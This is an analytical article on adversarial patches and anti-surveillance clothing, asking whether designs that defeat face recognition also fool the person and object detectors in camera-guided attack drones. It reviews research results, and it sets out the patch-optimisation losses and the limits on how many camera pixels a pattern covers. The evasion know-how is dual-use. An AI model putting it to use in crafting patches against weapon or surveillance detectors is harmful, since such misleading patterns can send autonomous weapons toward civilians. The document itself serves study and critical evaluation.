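# Physical Adversarial Patches and the Vision Classifiers in Autonomous Weapons

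## How weapons recognise targets with cameras, and what an adversarial patch is

An adversarial patch is a pattern optimised by computer to make an image-recognition model miss or mislabel the object carrying it. People can print it, paint it on a surface or wear it. Two of the best-known early examples were spectacle frames that defeated face recognition and a sticker that made an image classifier label a banana as a toaster.

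Attack drones now carry cameras and small computers that run image-recognition models of a related kind. Most of these systems help a pilot hit a target he has already chosen, and a few reportedly select targets themselves. Whether a pattern made to fool face recognition affects such a weapon depends on which model the weapon runs, how much of the pattern its camera can resolve, and whether a person or a program decides to attack.

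### Who picks the target

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that states have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Analysts often use the US Department of Defense's definition. The 2023 version, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Weapons that an operator can override also count, as long as they can carry on without him. Because the definition depends on the operator's role, a technically simple weapon can qualify.

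A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. In an older wording of its directive, the US Department of Defense barred such weapons on unmanned craft from choosing new targets if they lost their communications link. Many writers instead speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches the first term to semi-autonomous weapons and the second to autonomous weapons that an operator supervises.

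Suppose a pilot marks a truck on his screen and lets go of the stick, and then the radio link fails. If the drone hits that truck, it has followed his choice, but if it can switch to a different one, it is autonomous in the Pentagon's sense. The distinction is a little less clear in real systems. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose its own target but relied on a map that a human had drawn.

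### From the camera to the steering

*How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test that NPR reporters watched in a field outside Kyiv. The pilot of a Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a small drone from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, selected an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. A red flash on the monitor meant that the drone had locked on. The pilot took his hand off the stick, and the drone, which carried no explosive, flew itself to the car. The company says the onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres.

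Several programs have to work in sequence for that to happen. They start with the camera image, which reaches the computer as a grid of numbers many times a second. The most important factor at this stage is the number of pixels on target, meaning how many of those grid cells the object occupies. Take a hypothetical camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree field of view. At 500 metres a standing adult is about six pixels tall, and a pattern 40 centimetres wide on his chest covers little more than one pixel. At 50 metres he is nearly 60 pixels tall and the pattern is 13 pixels wide. A longer lens puts more pixels on the target, but many systems shrink the frame before analysing it, which leaves fewer.

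The image then goes to the detector, a model that finds objects and gives each one a box, a class and a confidence score. YOLOv5, a widely used open-source detector, proposes thousands of candidate boxes per frame. Each box has four numbers for position and size, an objectness score (the confidence that the box contains any object) and a score for every class. The program multiplies objectness by the class score, discards boxes that fall below a threshold, and merges those that overlap. The output is a short list of detections, such as "tank, 0.83" with its coordinates.

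A detector's list of object classes is fixed before the flight. The head of The Fourth Law's test team told NPR that his company's network was trained on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, light armoured vehicles, tanks and flying objects. The detector either ignores an object outside its list or gives it the nearest label.

Once a person or program has chosen a box, a tracker follows the object inside it from frame to frame by its appearance and movement. Many trackers do this without a class label. The steering program then measures how far the object is from the centre of the image and corrects the flight path to re-centre it.

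The decision to engage comes between detection and steering, and designs differ most at this step. According to the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Industries, whose account UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module* relays, the Kolibri 10 drone's software draws rectangles around possible targets and names their class, the operator confirms the attack, and the drone then homes in even if it loses the link. A person can also choose the area and the target classes before launch, or call off the attack while the radio still works. If the drone has no radio, a person can control the attack only through the choices made before launch.

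These differences determine what a patch could accomplish. A pilot who picks out a man on a video screen does not need the detector, and a conspicuous pattern on the man's coat may even help the pilot spot him. To work against that pilot's weapon, the patch would have to disrupt the tracker. A pattern that suppresses detection matters most when the weapon selects its target from the detector's output alone.

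### What the weapons in use contain

Nearly every public account of these systems comes from a manufacturer, a government at war, or investigators working from wreckage. The accounts broadly agree that, until now, armed forces have used machine vision at scale only in the last stage of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target, as Meduza's *NYT* (2026) states in its summary of a New York Times investigation.

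The fullest description for Ukraine is *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so that they run on cheap chips, and they often start from open-source vision software. Their target recognition, once limited to 300 metres, reached an average of 1 kilometre in combat and 2 kilometres in the best conditions, though these figures come largely from people who build or buy the equipment. The study found that humans still made the engagement decisions and that full autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield.

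Later reports are less clear about the operator's role. The US-made Hornet, which Ukraine has flown since spring 2026, reportedly lets an operator choose an object, which the software may have flagged, and then leave the drone to attack it. Some experts suspect that it can both choose and attack targets on its own, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL, but a spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-innovation initiative, said that a human always authorises the strike.

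The Russian Molniya drone shows how little recognition a weapon may need. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes it as a cheap drone that locks on to a moving, high-contrast object after the operator designates it, without classifying the object. A patch designed to change a class label would have no label to change in that version of the Molniya. Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with about 400 of the more expensive Lancets. The Lancet's maker advertises neural networks that recognise targets, and one operator described a software aid that takes over in the final approach. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one Lancet strike told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human's steering.

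The V2U is the Russian drone with the strongest claim to autonomy. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes Ukrainian military intelligence, which described the drone's key feature as the ability to search for and select targets without an operator. *AI-enabled Russian loitering munition built on Nvidia, Sony, Intel components* (SMG Conferences) lists a Sony IMX477 image sensor and a Jetson Orin, a small computer that Nvidia sells to students and robotics developers. CSIS adds a laser altimeter and, "reportedly", a trained YOLOv5 network. Drones that Ukraine recovered in mid-2025 had mobile-phone modems, but those from October and November had none, so no operator could have been steering the later ones.

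CSIS also writes that the V2U recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". That fits poorly with YOLOv5, which is designed to attach class labels to boxes, and the public evidence does not resolve the discrepancy. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says that software can readily recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers, but that a general claim to identify and attack enemy forces needs more qualification.

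The best-documented case of a weapon picking its own target is a strike on 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators concluded that operators had sent the drone toward the station and that its software was to choose the exact aim point, probably propane tanks. Meduza reports that the drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas, that none of them transmitted, and that their computers were unencrypted, so experts could read the stored terrain images and the code listing the kinds of object to attack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone hit an apartment building on its way in and never reached the tanks.

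This is good evidence that the design leaves the final choice to software, but weaker evidence about what happened in that one flight, because the investigators belong to one side in the war and the published article did not show the wreckage of the fatal drone. The aircraft was also a Molniya, evidently an experimental version with more on board than the mass-produced one.

Shortly after he was removed as defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in Crimea. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, claims that ten drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Kyiv has not confirmed this, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

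Ukrainian officials have also linked the Jetson Orin to an upgraded Shahed attack drone and to the S-71M cruise missile. The module is a general-purpose computer that can match terrain for navigation as well as look for tanks, so its presence alone doesn't prove that a weapon recognises targets. The sensors are even less certain. UNITED24 Media's *Russia deploys upgraded Shahed drones with Nvidia AI and Western tech* says only that the new Shahed "may" have a night-vision camera. The type of camera matters because printed colours may look quite different, or disappear, in a thermal image.

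These accounts describe systems that recognise tanks, trucks, fuel containers and sometimes people as a category, but none describes face recognition. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* gives "person" and "military truck" as typical classes. A face recognition system finds a face, aligns it, turns it into a vector of numbers and compares that vector with stored ones. Common models take in a crop of about 112 by 112 pixels, but with the hypothetical camera above, a face at 50 metres is five pixels wide. A zoom lens or a close approach would make the face larger in the image, and a handful of drones from one war is weak evidence of what other arsenals hold. But for the systems in the public record, a patch would have to fool object detectors and trackers.

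### How a designer makes a patch

Adversarial patches grew out of research on digital images. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a change too small for a person to notice could make a neural network give the wrong answer. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) traces how researchers then applied this idea in the physical world. In 2016 Alexey Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images and photographed them with a phone, and a large share still fooled the classifier. But printers generally lose fine detail, and cameras add blur and changes in lighting, so faint changes tend to disappear.

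The alternative was to stop hiding the change. Mahmood Sharif and colleagues had already printed patterned spectacle frames to evade a face recognition system, which *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) counts as the first physical attack on deep neural networks. In 2017 Tom Brown and colleagues published *Adversarial Patch* (2017), which gave the technique its name. Their patch could go anywhere in the camera's view, on any scene, and push the classifier toward a label of their choosing. The banana and the toaster come from this work. Its objective was

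$$\hat{p}=\arg\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\;t\sim T,\;l\sim L}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y}\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

Here *p* is the pattern and *p̂* the best one found. *X* is a collection of images, *T* a set of transformations such as rotation and scaling, and *L* a set of positions; *x*, *t* and *l* are random draws from them. *A* pastes the transformed pattern into the image, *ŷ* is the label the designer wants, and Pr is the probability the classifier gives that label. 𝔼 stands for the average over all the draws. (*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) prints this with a minimum in place of the maximum, which would make the toaster less likely.)

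Work on surveillance cameras uses a more general form, which covers detectors, trackers and face recognition alike. With the physical constraints of Nguyen and colleagues split into their two usual parts, it reads

$$p^{*}=\arg\min_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\;t\sim T}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(h_\theta(t(M(p,x))))\big]+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{print}}(p)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}(p)$$

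*M* maps the pattern onto a shirt, hat or vehicle in image *x*, and *t* changes the brightness, blur, size or angle of the result to imitate the effects of a camera. *h* is the target model and *θ* its weights. 𝓛_task is high when the model succeeds at its task and low when it fails, and *p*\* is the pattern that makes the whole sum smallest.

The other two terms keep the pattern physically possible. 𝓛_print, the non-printability score, sums the distance between each pixel's colour and the nearest printable colour. 𝓛_smooth, the total variation, sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises fine speckle that a lens would blur away. *α* and *β* set the weights of these two terms relative to the task term.

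The designer finds *p*\* by gradient descent. Training a network ordinarily means showing it images and adjusting its weights to reduce its errors, but here the weights stay fixed and the computer adjusts the pattern instead. It pastes the current pattern into a batch of images, runs the model, calculates which small colour change to each pixel of the pattern would lower the total, makes those changes, and repeats the process.

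This averaging is called expectation over transformation. Suppose a detector normally gives a person a score of 0.9. One pattern lowers the score to zero from straight ahead but leaves it at 0.9 from the nine other angles in a simulation, for an average of 0.81. A second pattern lowers it to 0.4 from every angle. The optimisation selects the second because its average is lower, even though the first works better from straight ahead. *APRICOT* (2019), a dataset of printed patches aimed at object detectors, used this method because whoever makes a patch does not know where the photographer will stand.

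The average covers only the conditions that designers simulate. According to *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023), Kevin Eykholt and colleagues warned that purely synthetic transformations can miss subtleties of the physical world and so produce weaker attacks. *AdvScene* (2026) argues that expectation over transformation, smoothness and printability improve how designers generate patches but do not show how a finished patch behaves as the view changes. A patch optimised to work when it fills much of the frame can't be assumed to work when it is only a few pixels across.

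### Hiding a target and creating one

Brown's classifier gave one label to the whole picture. A detector is harder to fool because many candidate boxes can cover the same person, and the detector still finds the person if even one box scores above the threshold. Evasion, the attack that makes a detector miss an object, therefore has to push the scores of all these boxes below the threshold. Its task term usually uses the objectness score, the score for "person", or both.

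Misclassification leaves the box in place but changes its label. It can be untargeted, where any wrong label will do, or targeted, where the designer wants a particular one. To someone who only wants to avoid attack, misclassification may seem equivalent to a missed detection, since a tank labelled as a tractor is as safe as one the software misses, provided tractors are not on the target list.

Evasion and misclassification have different consequences for everyone else. Evasion removes a target from the weapon's list, and the weapon may then go elsewhere. CSIS reports that in May 2025 seven V2Us left their planned mission after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, and attacked there. Misclassification can add something to the list that does not belong, such as an ambulance that the detector labels as a military truck. An enemy could cause this on purpose, but it might also happen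 by accident, because a designer who optimises a pattern against one model can't control how a different model will label it.

The same danger can arise without a patch. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a model that learns to recognise military buses should not apply that label to school buses. An operator who checks the picture before confirming the target has a chance to notice the error, but nobody has that chance with a drone like the one at Zaporizhzhia.

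### What the designer knows, and how researchers measure the effect

Gradient descent needs the model's weights or a good substitute. In a white-box attack, the designer has full access to the target model. In a black-box attack, he cannot inspect it, though he can sometimes submit images and see the outputs. If he has no contact with the target at all, he optimises the pattern on a model he does have and hopes it transfers, meaning that it also works on a model, task or sensor he did not optimise it for. Brown and colleagues optimised their patch against several classifiers at once, and according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), it worked in both white-box and black-box tests.

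A fielded weapon is normally a black box to an attacker, but a captured one can reveal how its software works. According to CSIS, Ukrainian companies encrypt their onboard software so that a captured drone gives little away. The computers from Zaporizhzhia had no encryption. If investigators recovered the network's weights along with the list of classes, they have what a white-box attack requires, but the public accounts do not mention weights. Because developers often build on open-source models, a patch designer can also make a fair guess at the type of network, though not at how retraining on combat footage has changed it.

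One of the two main ways researchers report results is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the patch has its intended effect. Its meaning depends on what counts as a trial. If each frame of a 30-frame-per-second video is a trial, a patch that hides a person with an 80 percent success rate still lets the detector find them about six times a second. A study that counts whole video clips, or only people the detector had found without the patch, will get a different rate from the same footage.

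Average precision (AP) is a standard measure of a detector's performance. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by enough, often half of their combined area. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, and AP summarises this trade-off as a single number from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. The average of AP across classes is called mean average precision (mAP). AP can fall because the detector misses people or because it raises false alarms, so a lower AP does not by itself show that a patch hides people.

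Either figure needs a comparison, because a sheet of cardboard in front of a person's chest will lower a detector's score whatever is printed on it, by covering part of him. Careful studies therefore repeat the trial with a control patch, a random or plain pattern of the same size. *ImageNet-Patch* compares classifiers' accuracy under optimised patches with their accuracy under random ones. The difference shows how much of the effect comes from the optimisation.

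## Do designs that defeat face recognition also fool person and object detectors?

Designs that defeat face recognition probably don't fool person or object detectors in most cases. Patterned glasses can make a face recognition system misidentify the wearer, but they don't cover the torso, arms and legs, which a person detector relies on heavily. The two kinds of software also compute different scores, so there is no particular reason to expect a design that lowers one score to affect the other.

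A face recognition system contains a face detector, which finds faces, and a recogniser, which identifies them. Journalists and clothing companies also use "facial recognition" for person detectors, which do neither. This loose usage makes the question harder than it should be, because a design tested on one of these programs often gets credit for defeating all of them.

### What each attack tries to change

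A face recognition system compares a face's vector with stored vectors by measuring the distance between them. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (Xiao, Gao and colleagues, 2021) uses the squared distance. To verify an identity, as at a phone's lock screen, the system checks whether the distance is below a threshold. To identify a stranger, it finds the nearest vector in a gallery of stored faces. Avoiding recognition, which the literature calls dodging, requires a pattern that moves the wearer's vector away from their own stored one, while impersonation requires a pattern that moves it toward someone else's.

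A face-detection attack aims at the face detector, so that the recogniser never receives a face. A person-detector attack ignores the face and lowers the score of the box around the whole body. Written so that the designer tries to make each one as small as possible, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recognition}}(p)=-\lVert f(\tilde{x})-f(x_t)\rVert_2^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{face detection}}(p)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log S_i(\tilde{x})$$

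$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{person detection}}(p)=\max_{j}\big[o_j(\tilde{x})\,c_j(\tilde{x})\big]$$

Here *x̃* is the image containing the pattern *p*. In the first line, *f* turns a face into a vector and *x_t* is the stored photograph of the wearer; an impersonator would use the target's photograph and drop the minus sign. In the second, *S_i* is the face score of one of the *N* candidate boxes that closely overlap the real face. In the third, *o_j* is the objectness score of box *j* and *c_j* is its score for "person". The face-detection loss comes from *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2019), where it has the opposite sign and is maximised. The person-detection loss follows one that Nguyen and colleagues describe for a patch against YOLO. All three losses omit averaging over many images and the printability terms.

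Suppose a recogniser accepts a match when the squared distance is below 1.2, and a man's spectacles raise his distance from 0.6 to 1.8. The system rejects him, so the attack has worked. The face detector may still score his face at 0.99 and the person detector may still score his body at 0.95, because the loss that the designer minimised included neither score. The face detector had to find his face before the recogniser could process it.

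Hiding the face altogether doesn't hide the body either. A useful person detector has to find people who walk away from the camera, turn their heads or wear helmets, so its training images include plenty of people without a visible face. Conversely, a shirt that suppresses the "person" box leaves the face visible, and a face detector that searches the whole image will find it. But if a system looks for faces only inside the boxes drawn by a person detector, the shirt could indirectly block face recognition too.

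Face designs are also at a disadvantage because they are small. Spectacles that measure 15 by 5 cm, lenses included, cover less than 1 percent of the detection box around a person 175 cm tall, if the box is 50 cm wide. The patch that hid people from a detector in *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras* (Thys, 2019) was about 40 by 40 cm, which would cover 18 percent of the same box.

A small pattern can still have a large effect on a detector if the designer optimised it against that detector. Nguyen and colleagues describe a printed patch by Lee and Kolter that made YOLO miss objects elsewhere in the picture, some of them far from the patch. Spectacles made to fool a face recogniser lack this advantage because they were not optimised against a detector.

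### Spectacles, hats and patches on the forehead

Sharif and colleagues' 2016 spectacle frames attacked the recogniser. Yang and colleagues say the frames could let the wearer escape recognition or pass as another person. Komkov and Petiushko later did something similar with AdvHat, a printed sticker on a hat. Experimenters can score such an attack only if the system finds a face, since otherwise there is no vector to compare. We therefore could not infer from even a perfect success rate whether the spectacles would fool a person detector.

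An adversarial pattern can fit one model so closely that it works poorly on another model that does the same job. Xiao and colleagues optimised patterns on one face recogniser and tested them on others, using 400 pairs of photographs for dodging and 400 for impersonation from each face dataset. As they allowed larger changes to the pixels, the effect on the other recognisers first grew and then shrank. They attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the patterns had come to depend on quirks of the model used to make them.

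To address this, they had a face-generating model draw the pattern, which restricted it to features such as eyes and brows. Transfer improved, which they attribute to different recognisers responding to face-like features in related ways. A person detector relies much less on the shape of an eyebrow, so this method probably does little to help the pattern transfer to one.

Hiding a face from a face detector is a separate problem, which Yang and colleagues measured with good controls. They digitally pasted patches, each half as wide as the face, onto foreheads in WIDER FACE, a collection of 32,203 photographs with nearly 394,000 marked faces. They counted a face as found only if its score exceeded 0.99, a strict threshold that keeps false alarms rare.

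In the easiest subset of photographs, the detector found 73.4 percent of faces when no patch was worn. With a square of random noise on the forehead it found 54.9 percent, and pictures of a parachute, a lemon, a bottle or a banana gave much the same result. With the optimised patch it found 2.7 percent. Covering the forehead accounts for about 18 points of the fall, and the optimisation for another 52.

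The optimised patches came to look like faces, whether the starting image was noise, a lemon or a complicated scene, and they did so with different detectors and positions on the face. The loss partly explains this, because it lowered the scores of boxes around the real face but did not penalise new detections in the patch. The detector constantly found faces there, and precision fell from 99.0 to 2.7 percent, so almost everything it reported as a face was false. An ordinary photograph of a face in the same place was much less effective, and the detector still found between 30 and 40 percent of the real faces.

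Yang and colleagues then changed the loss so that it also penalised false face detections. The best of the new patches kept the detector's precision at 98.2 percent, but the detector found 20.6 percent of the faces, more than with the earlier patches. The attack weakened further as the patch shrank. The detector found 35.4 percent of faces with the patch at 90 percent of its original size, 55.9 percent at 70 percent, and 62.5 percent at 60 percent. By 70 percent, the optimised patch reduced detection no more than the full-sized square of noise did.

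Patches also transferred between face detectors, though unevenly. The researchers made patches on three other detectors and tested them on their own detector, which found between 3.8 and 29.9 percent of the easy faces. The most effective patch, which produced the 3.8 percent figure, was made on a detector that contained the researchers' own as a component, so that result is hardly a test of transfer to an unrelated detector.

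These experiments suggest that the designs probably won't hide their wearers from person detectors. The optimisation produced facial features because face detectors respond to them. A person detector has no "face" class to disrupt, and a second, slightly garbled face on someone's forehead might even make it more likely to detect a person, though only a trial could show that.

### Patterns beside the face

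A print on a shirt or a wall lies outside the box that a face detector draws. In *Enhancing Remote Adversarial Patch Attacks on Face Detectors with Tiling and Scaling*, Okano, Ito and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a pattern can still interfere by placing patches away from the face and running S3FD, a common face detector. Their baseline was the faces that S3FD had found without a patch, so every miss in the results comes from the pattern.

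One test used 3,000 faces from indoor recordings of people walking. The face detector S3FD still found 2,977 of them with DPatch, a method that other researchers had devised for general object detectors, and 2,967 with Lee and Kolter's method. Okano and colleagues then filled the whole background behind each person with copies of a patch they had optimised for the purpose, and S3FD still found 1,967. In press-conference videos, where most faces are large, it detected 3,227 of 3,315 faces even with the background filled this way. The paper does not specify whether the two older methods were re-optimised against S3FD. If they were not, the comparison overstates the new method's advantage, but the result with the filled background is striking even without the comparison.

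The researchers offer two explanations. First, developers build face detectors to find tiny faces, so the detectors judge each candidate from a small area around it, and a pattern farther away has little effect. Second, a face detector has only two classes, "face" and "background". An attack on a general object detector can shift its classification of a dog toward "cat", but a face detector has no class similar to "face", and making a face register as background takes a much larger change.

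The same experiment shows that average precision (AP) can be a very misleading measure of how well a design hides faces. Lee and Kolter's method reduced AP to 0.04 out of 1, but S3FD still found nearly every face. AP fell because S3FD also reported 38,235 faces that did not exist. The wallpaper hid a third of the faces, yet AP stayed at 0.999.

Yang and colleagues explain how that second result can happen. AP depends on how a detector ranks its boxes, so a patch can push every real face below the threshold that a working system would use without changing AP, as long as the faces still rank above everything else. For a weapon, flooding and hiding are opposite outcomes, because flooding adds targets and hiding removes them.

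### Make-up, masks and lights

Artists and designers were making anti-surveillance fashion before most of this research began. The best-known project is CV Dazzle, by the American artist Adam Harvey, which uses make-up and hairstyles to create what he calls an "anti-face". His advice, as Nguyen and colleagues summarise it, includes covering the bridge of the nose, breaking up the oval of the head, changing the contrast and avoiding symmetry.

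These tips make sense against the face detectors of the time, such as Viola-Jones, which was the standard program for many years and compared the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. The eyes are usually darker than the cheeks and the bridge of the nose, so a dark stripe across the nose or a pale patch around one eye can upset several of these comparisons at once. Modern neural networks are trained on faces in shadow, in profile, behind sunglasses and under heavy make-up, and they do not depend on a short list of comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that hand-made designs can mislead only simple detectors, though this is a judgement about the whole group rather than a measured failure rate for CV Dazzle.

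Their survey lists many similar designs. A Polish designer made a mask of brass discs and bars that sits on the cheeks and between the eyes. Japan's National Institute of Informatics built glasses with lights around the eyes and nose that confuse face detection. A purple scarf carries about 1,200 computer-made "faces" to overwhelm the software with false matches. None of these objects changes the body's outline, which a person detector would look for.

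One mask in the survey shows that two detectors can use the same features without having the same weaknesses. Its designer used an optimisation program to arrange lines in the shape of a face, to defeat a face detector that counts edge directions in small cells of the image. The detector missed the real face and reported the mask instead. The leading pedestrian detectors of the 2000s counted edge directions in the same way, but they compared the counts with the outline of a standing body. A few misplaced lines at head height would have been only a small disturbance to an otherwise good match.

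### What could carry over, and one test across tasks

Some effect could carry over from one task to another, because modern face and object detectors often start from similar networks. Yang and colleagues built their face detector from a network already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and developers of object detectors often do the same. The early layers of these networks respond to edges, colours and simple textures, whatever the task. A pattern that triggers unusually strong responses in those layers might disturb both a face detector and a person detector.

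A direct test would be to film people in patterned spectacles and in plain ones, run a person detector on both sets of footage, and compare the scores. Without such a test, the best indication comes from patches that researchers made for image classifiers and then tried on object detectors. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) took patches from ImageNet-Patch, a collection optimised against three older classifiers, and pasted them into photographs from COCO, a standard collection for testing detectors. They also added artificial noise to the patched images. The scores below are mean average precision out of 100, and the last column is the share of the original score that the patch alone removed.

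| Detector | No patch | Patch | Patch and noise | Loss from patch alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 36.88 | 33.62 | 20.89 | 9% |
| YOLOv8 | 36.69 | 33.41 | 15.87 | 9% |
| YOLOv9 | 51.87 | 47.49 | 34.70 | 8% |
| YOLOv10 | 38.22 | 35.20 | 19.35 | 8% |
| YOLOv11 | 45.66 | 41.51 | 25.54 | 9% |

Kumar and Agarwal conclude that the attack transfers from classification to detection, but the results in the patch column support this only weakly. All five detectors lost 8 or 9 percent of their score, although they differ in design and initial performance. One would expect such an even loss if the patch simply covered part of each picture, and the comparison includes no control patch to rule this out. It also gives no separate score for people, so the loss might be mostly in other classes.

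The drops are much larger in the column with noise, where YOLOv8 falls by more than half. But the table has no column for noise without a patch, and noise harms detectors by itself. If noise alone had taken YOLOv8 down to 18, the patch would have added about two points of damage. If noise alone had taken it only to 30, the patch and noise together would have an effect that neither has separately. The published figures are consistent with either case. A cheap drone camera at dusk also produces noisy images, and a detector that struggles with them will struggle whether or not anybody is wearing a pattern.

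Results on classifiers in the same paper suggest how well a patch works on models it wasn't made for. On ResNet-18, one of the three original targets, accuracy fell from 76 to 30 percent and the attack succeeded in 46 percent of trials. On ResNet-50, a deeper network of the same family, accuracy fell from 83 to 61 percent, but the attack succeeded in only 7 percent of trials. Success apparently means that the classifier gave the particular wrong label the designer wanted. Most of the drop in accuracy on ResNet-50 therefore came from general confusion or from the patch simply covering the object, and very little came from the intended effect.

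A design made to defeat face recognition should, if anything, carry over less well than these patches. Image classifiers and object detectors both train on pictures of whole scenes and on many of the same kinds of object. A face recogniser trains on tightly cropped faces to tell one face from another. The features that distinguish two brothers' faces don't help a detector tell a man from a lamp post.

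### What anti-surveillance clothing is made to defeat

Some clothing sold to defeat face recognition was designed for use against person detectors. Cap_able, an Italian fashion company, sells knitwear with coloured patterns generated by an algorithm. Dezeen's *Cap_able blocks facial recognition software with knitted clothing* reported that the garments protect the wearer's facial identity, but also that the company had tested them with YOLO, an object detector. New Atlas carried a company video titled "Test facial recognition with YOLO".

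The garments described in Frontiere's *The inventor of the sweaters that block facial recognition* attack a person detector. According to the article, YOLO fails to label the wearers as people and detects dogs, zebras or giraffes in the fabric instead. YOLO in its usual form has classes for people and several animals, but it does not recognise faces.

NtechLab, which sells face recognition software, ran its product on Cap_able's demonstration video. It told Biometric Update, in *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion*, that the software had detected every face, and it supplied videos of face detection and face recognition working on people in the garments. NtechLab has an interest in saying so, and it chose what to show. Still, the result is what one would expect from the losses, and it agrees with the experiments of Okano and colleagues, in which S3FD still found about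 99 percent of the faces when a single patch lay elsewhere in the picture. Both companies can be right, since a sweater can make YOLO classify its wearer as a zebra without preventing a recogniser from identifying his face.

The German artist Simon Weckert has been more specific about his own garment, a shirt with blurred green and pink shapes that he released in 2026. In *Digital Camouflage* (2026), he says that it targets the features object detectors use to find a human figure, and that he developed and tested it against YOLO. He trained the pattern with open-source software from Hu and colleagues' research on patterned clothing. In Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance*, he describes showing the detector a candidate pattern, measuring how confidently it still found the person, adjusting the pattern and trying again. This process minimizes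 a person-detection loss and doesn't use a face vector.

Weckert made the shirt in response to new police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a square in Berlin, but he does not claim that it works on them. He warns that results depend on the AI model, distance, angle and light. Dorn (2026), in *A Vividly Patterned Digital Camouflage Shirt Designed to Confuse AI Detection Systems*, quotes him calling the shirt an art project, not a security product.

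At least one independent observer has tried such a shirt against a person detector. In 404 Media's *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, the reporter describes standing in front of a camera while a screen showed a green box around him with the word "PERSON". The box vanished when he held the shirt in front of himself and came back when he took it away. The demonstration is persuasive for that camera and that model at close range. But holding up a shirt also hides the chest and part of the arms, so the demonstration needs a comparison using the same gesture with a plain shirt.

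A garment like Weckert's targets person detectors, the kind of program a drone would use to look for people, but it may not work reliably. Xu's *Adversarial T-Shirt! Evading Person Detectors in a Physical World* reports a 57 percent success rate in physical trials against YOLOv2, an old version of the YOLO detector. Clothing sold as "anti-facial recognition" could be designed against either face recognition or person detection, so a buyer's only useful guide is the model on which the maker tested the pattern.

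### How many pixels reach the detector

Everything so far assumes that the camera can see the pattern. Whether it can is a matter of geometry. If an image is *W* pixels wide, the lens covers an angle *φ*, and an object of size *s* is at range *R*, the object spans roughly

$$n=\frac{W\,s}{2R\tan(\varphi/2)}$$

pixels. The hypothetical camera used earlier, with 1,920 pixels across 60 degrees, covers about 115 metres from side to side at a range of 100 metres. Each pixel then takes in 6 cm of the scene. The table gives the result for a spectacle frame 15 cm wide, a shirt print 40 cm wide and a standing person 175 cm tall. The second figure in each cell applies after the software has shrunk the image to 640 pixels across, a common input size for YOLO detectors.

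| Range | Spectacle frame | Shirt print | Standing person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 2.5 / 0.8 | 6.7 / 2.2 | 29 / 10 |
| 50 m | 5 / 1.7 | 13 / 4.4 | 58 / 19 |
| 20 m | 12 / 4.2 | 33 / 11 | 145 / 48 |
| 10 m | 25 / 8.3 | 67 / 22 | 291 / 97 |

At 100 metres the spectacles are two or three pixels wide, and the pattern covers only the rims. A rim 1 cm thick fills about a sixth of a pixel, so the camera blends its colours with the skin and glass around it into a slightly darker smudge. Once the image is shrunk, the spectacles fit inside a single pixel. Even if the pattern could affect a person detector at close range, it cannot do so at this distance, because its detail is lost before the image reaches the detector.

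The shirt print does only slightly better. Yang and colleagues stored their face patch as a grid of 128 by 128 pixels, or 16,384 coloured squares. A square print seven pixels wide reaches the detector as about 49 squares, each an average of neighbouring colours, and shrinking the image reduces these to four or five. A designer can allow for some of this loss by using large blocks of colour, but having only four or five blocks limits what the design can do.

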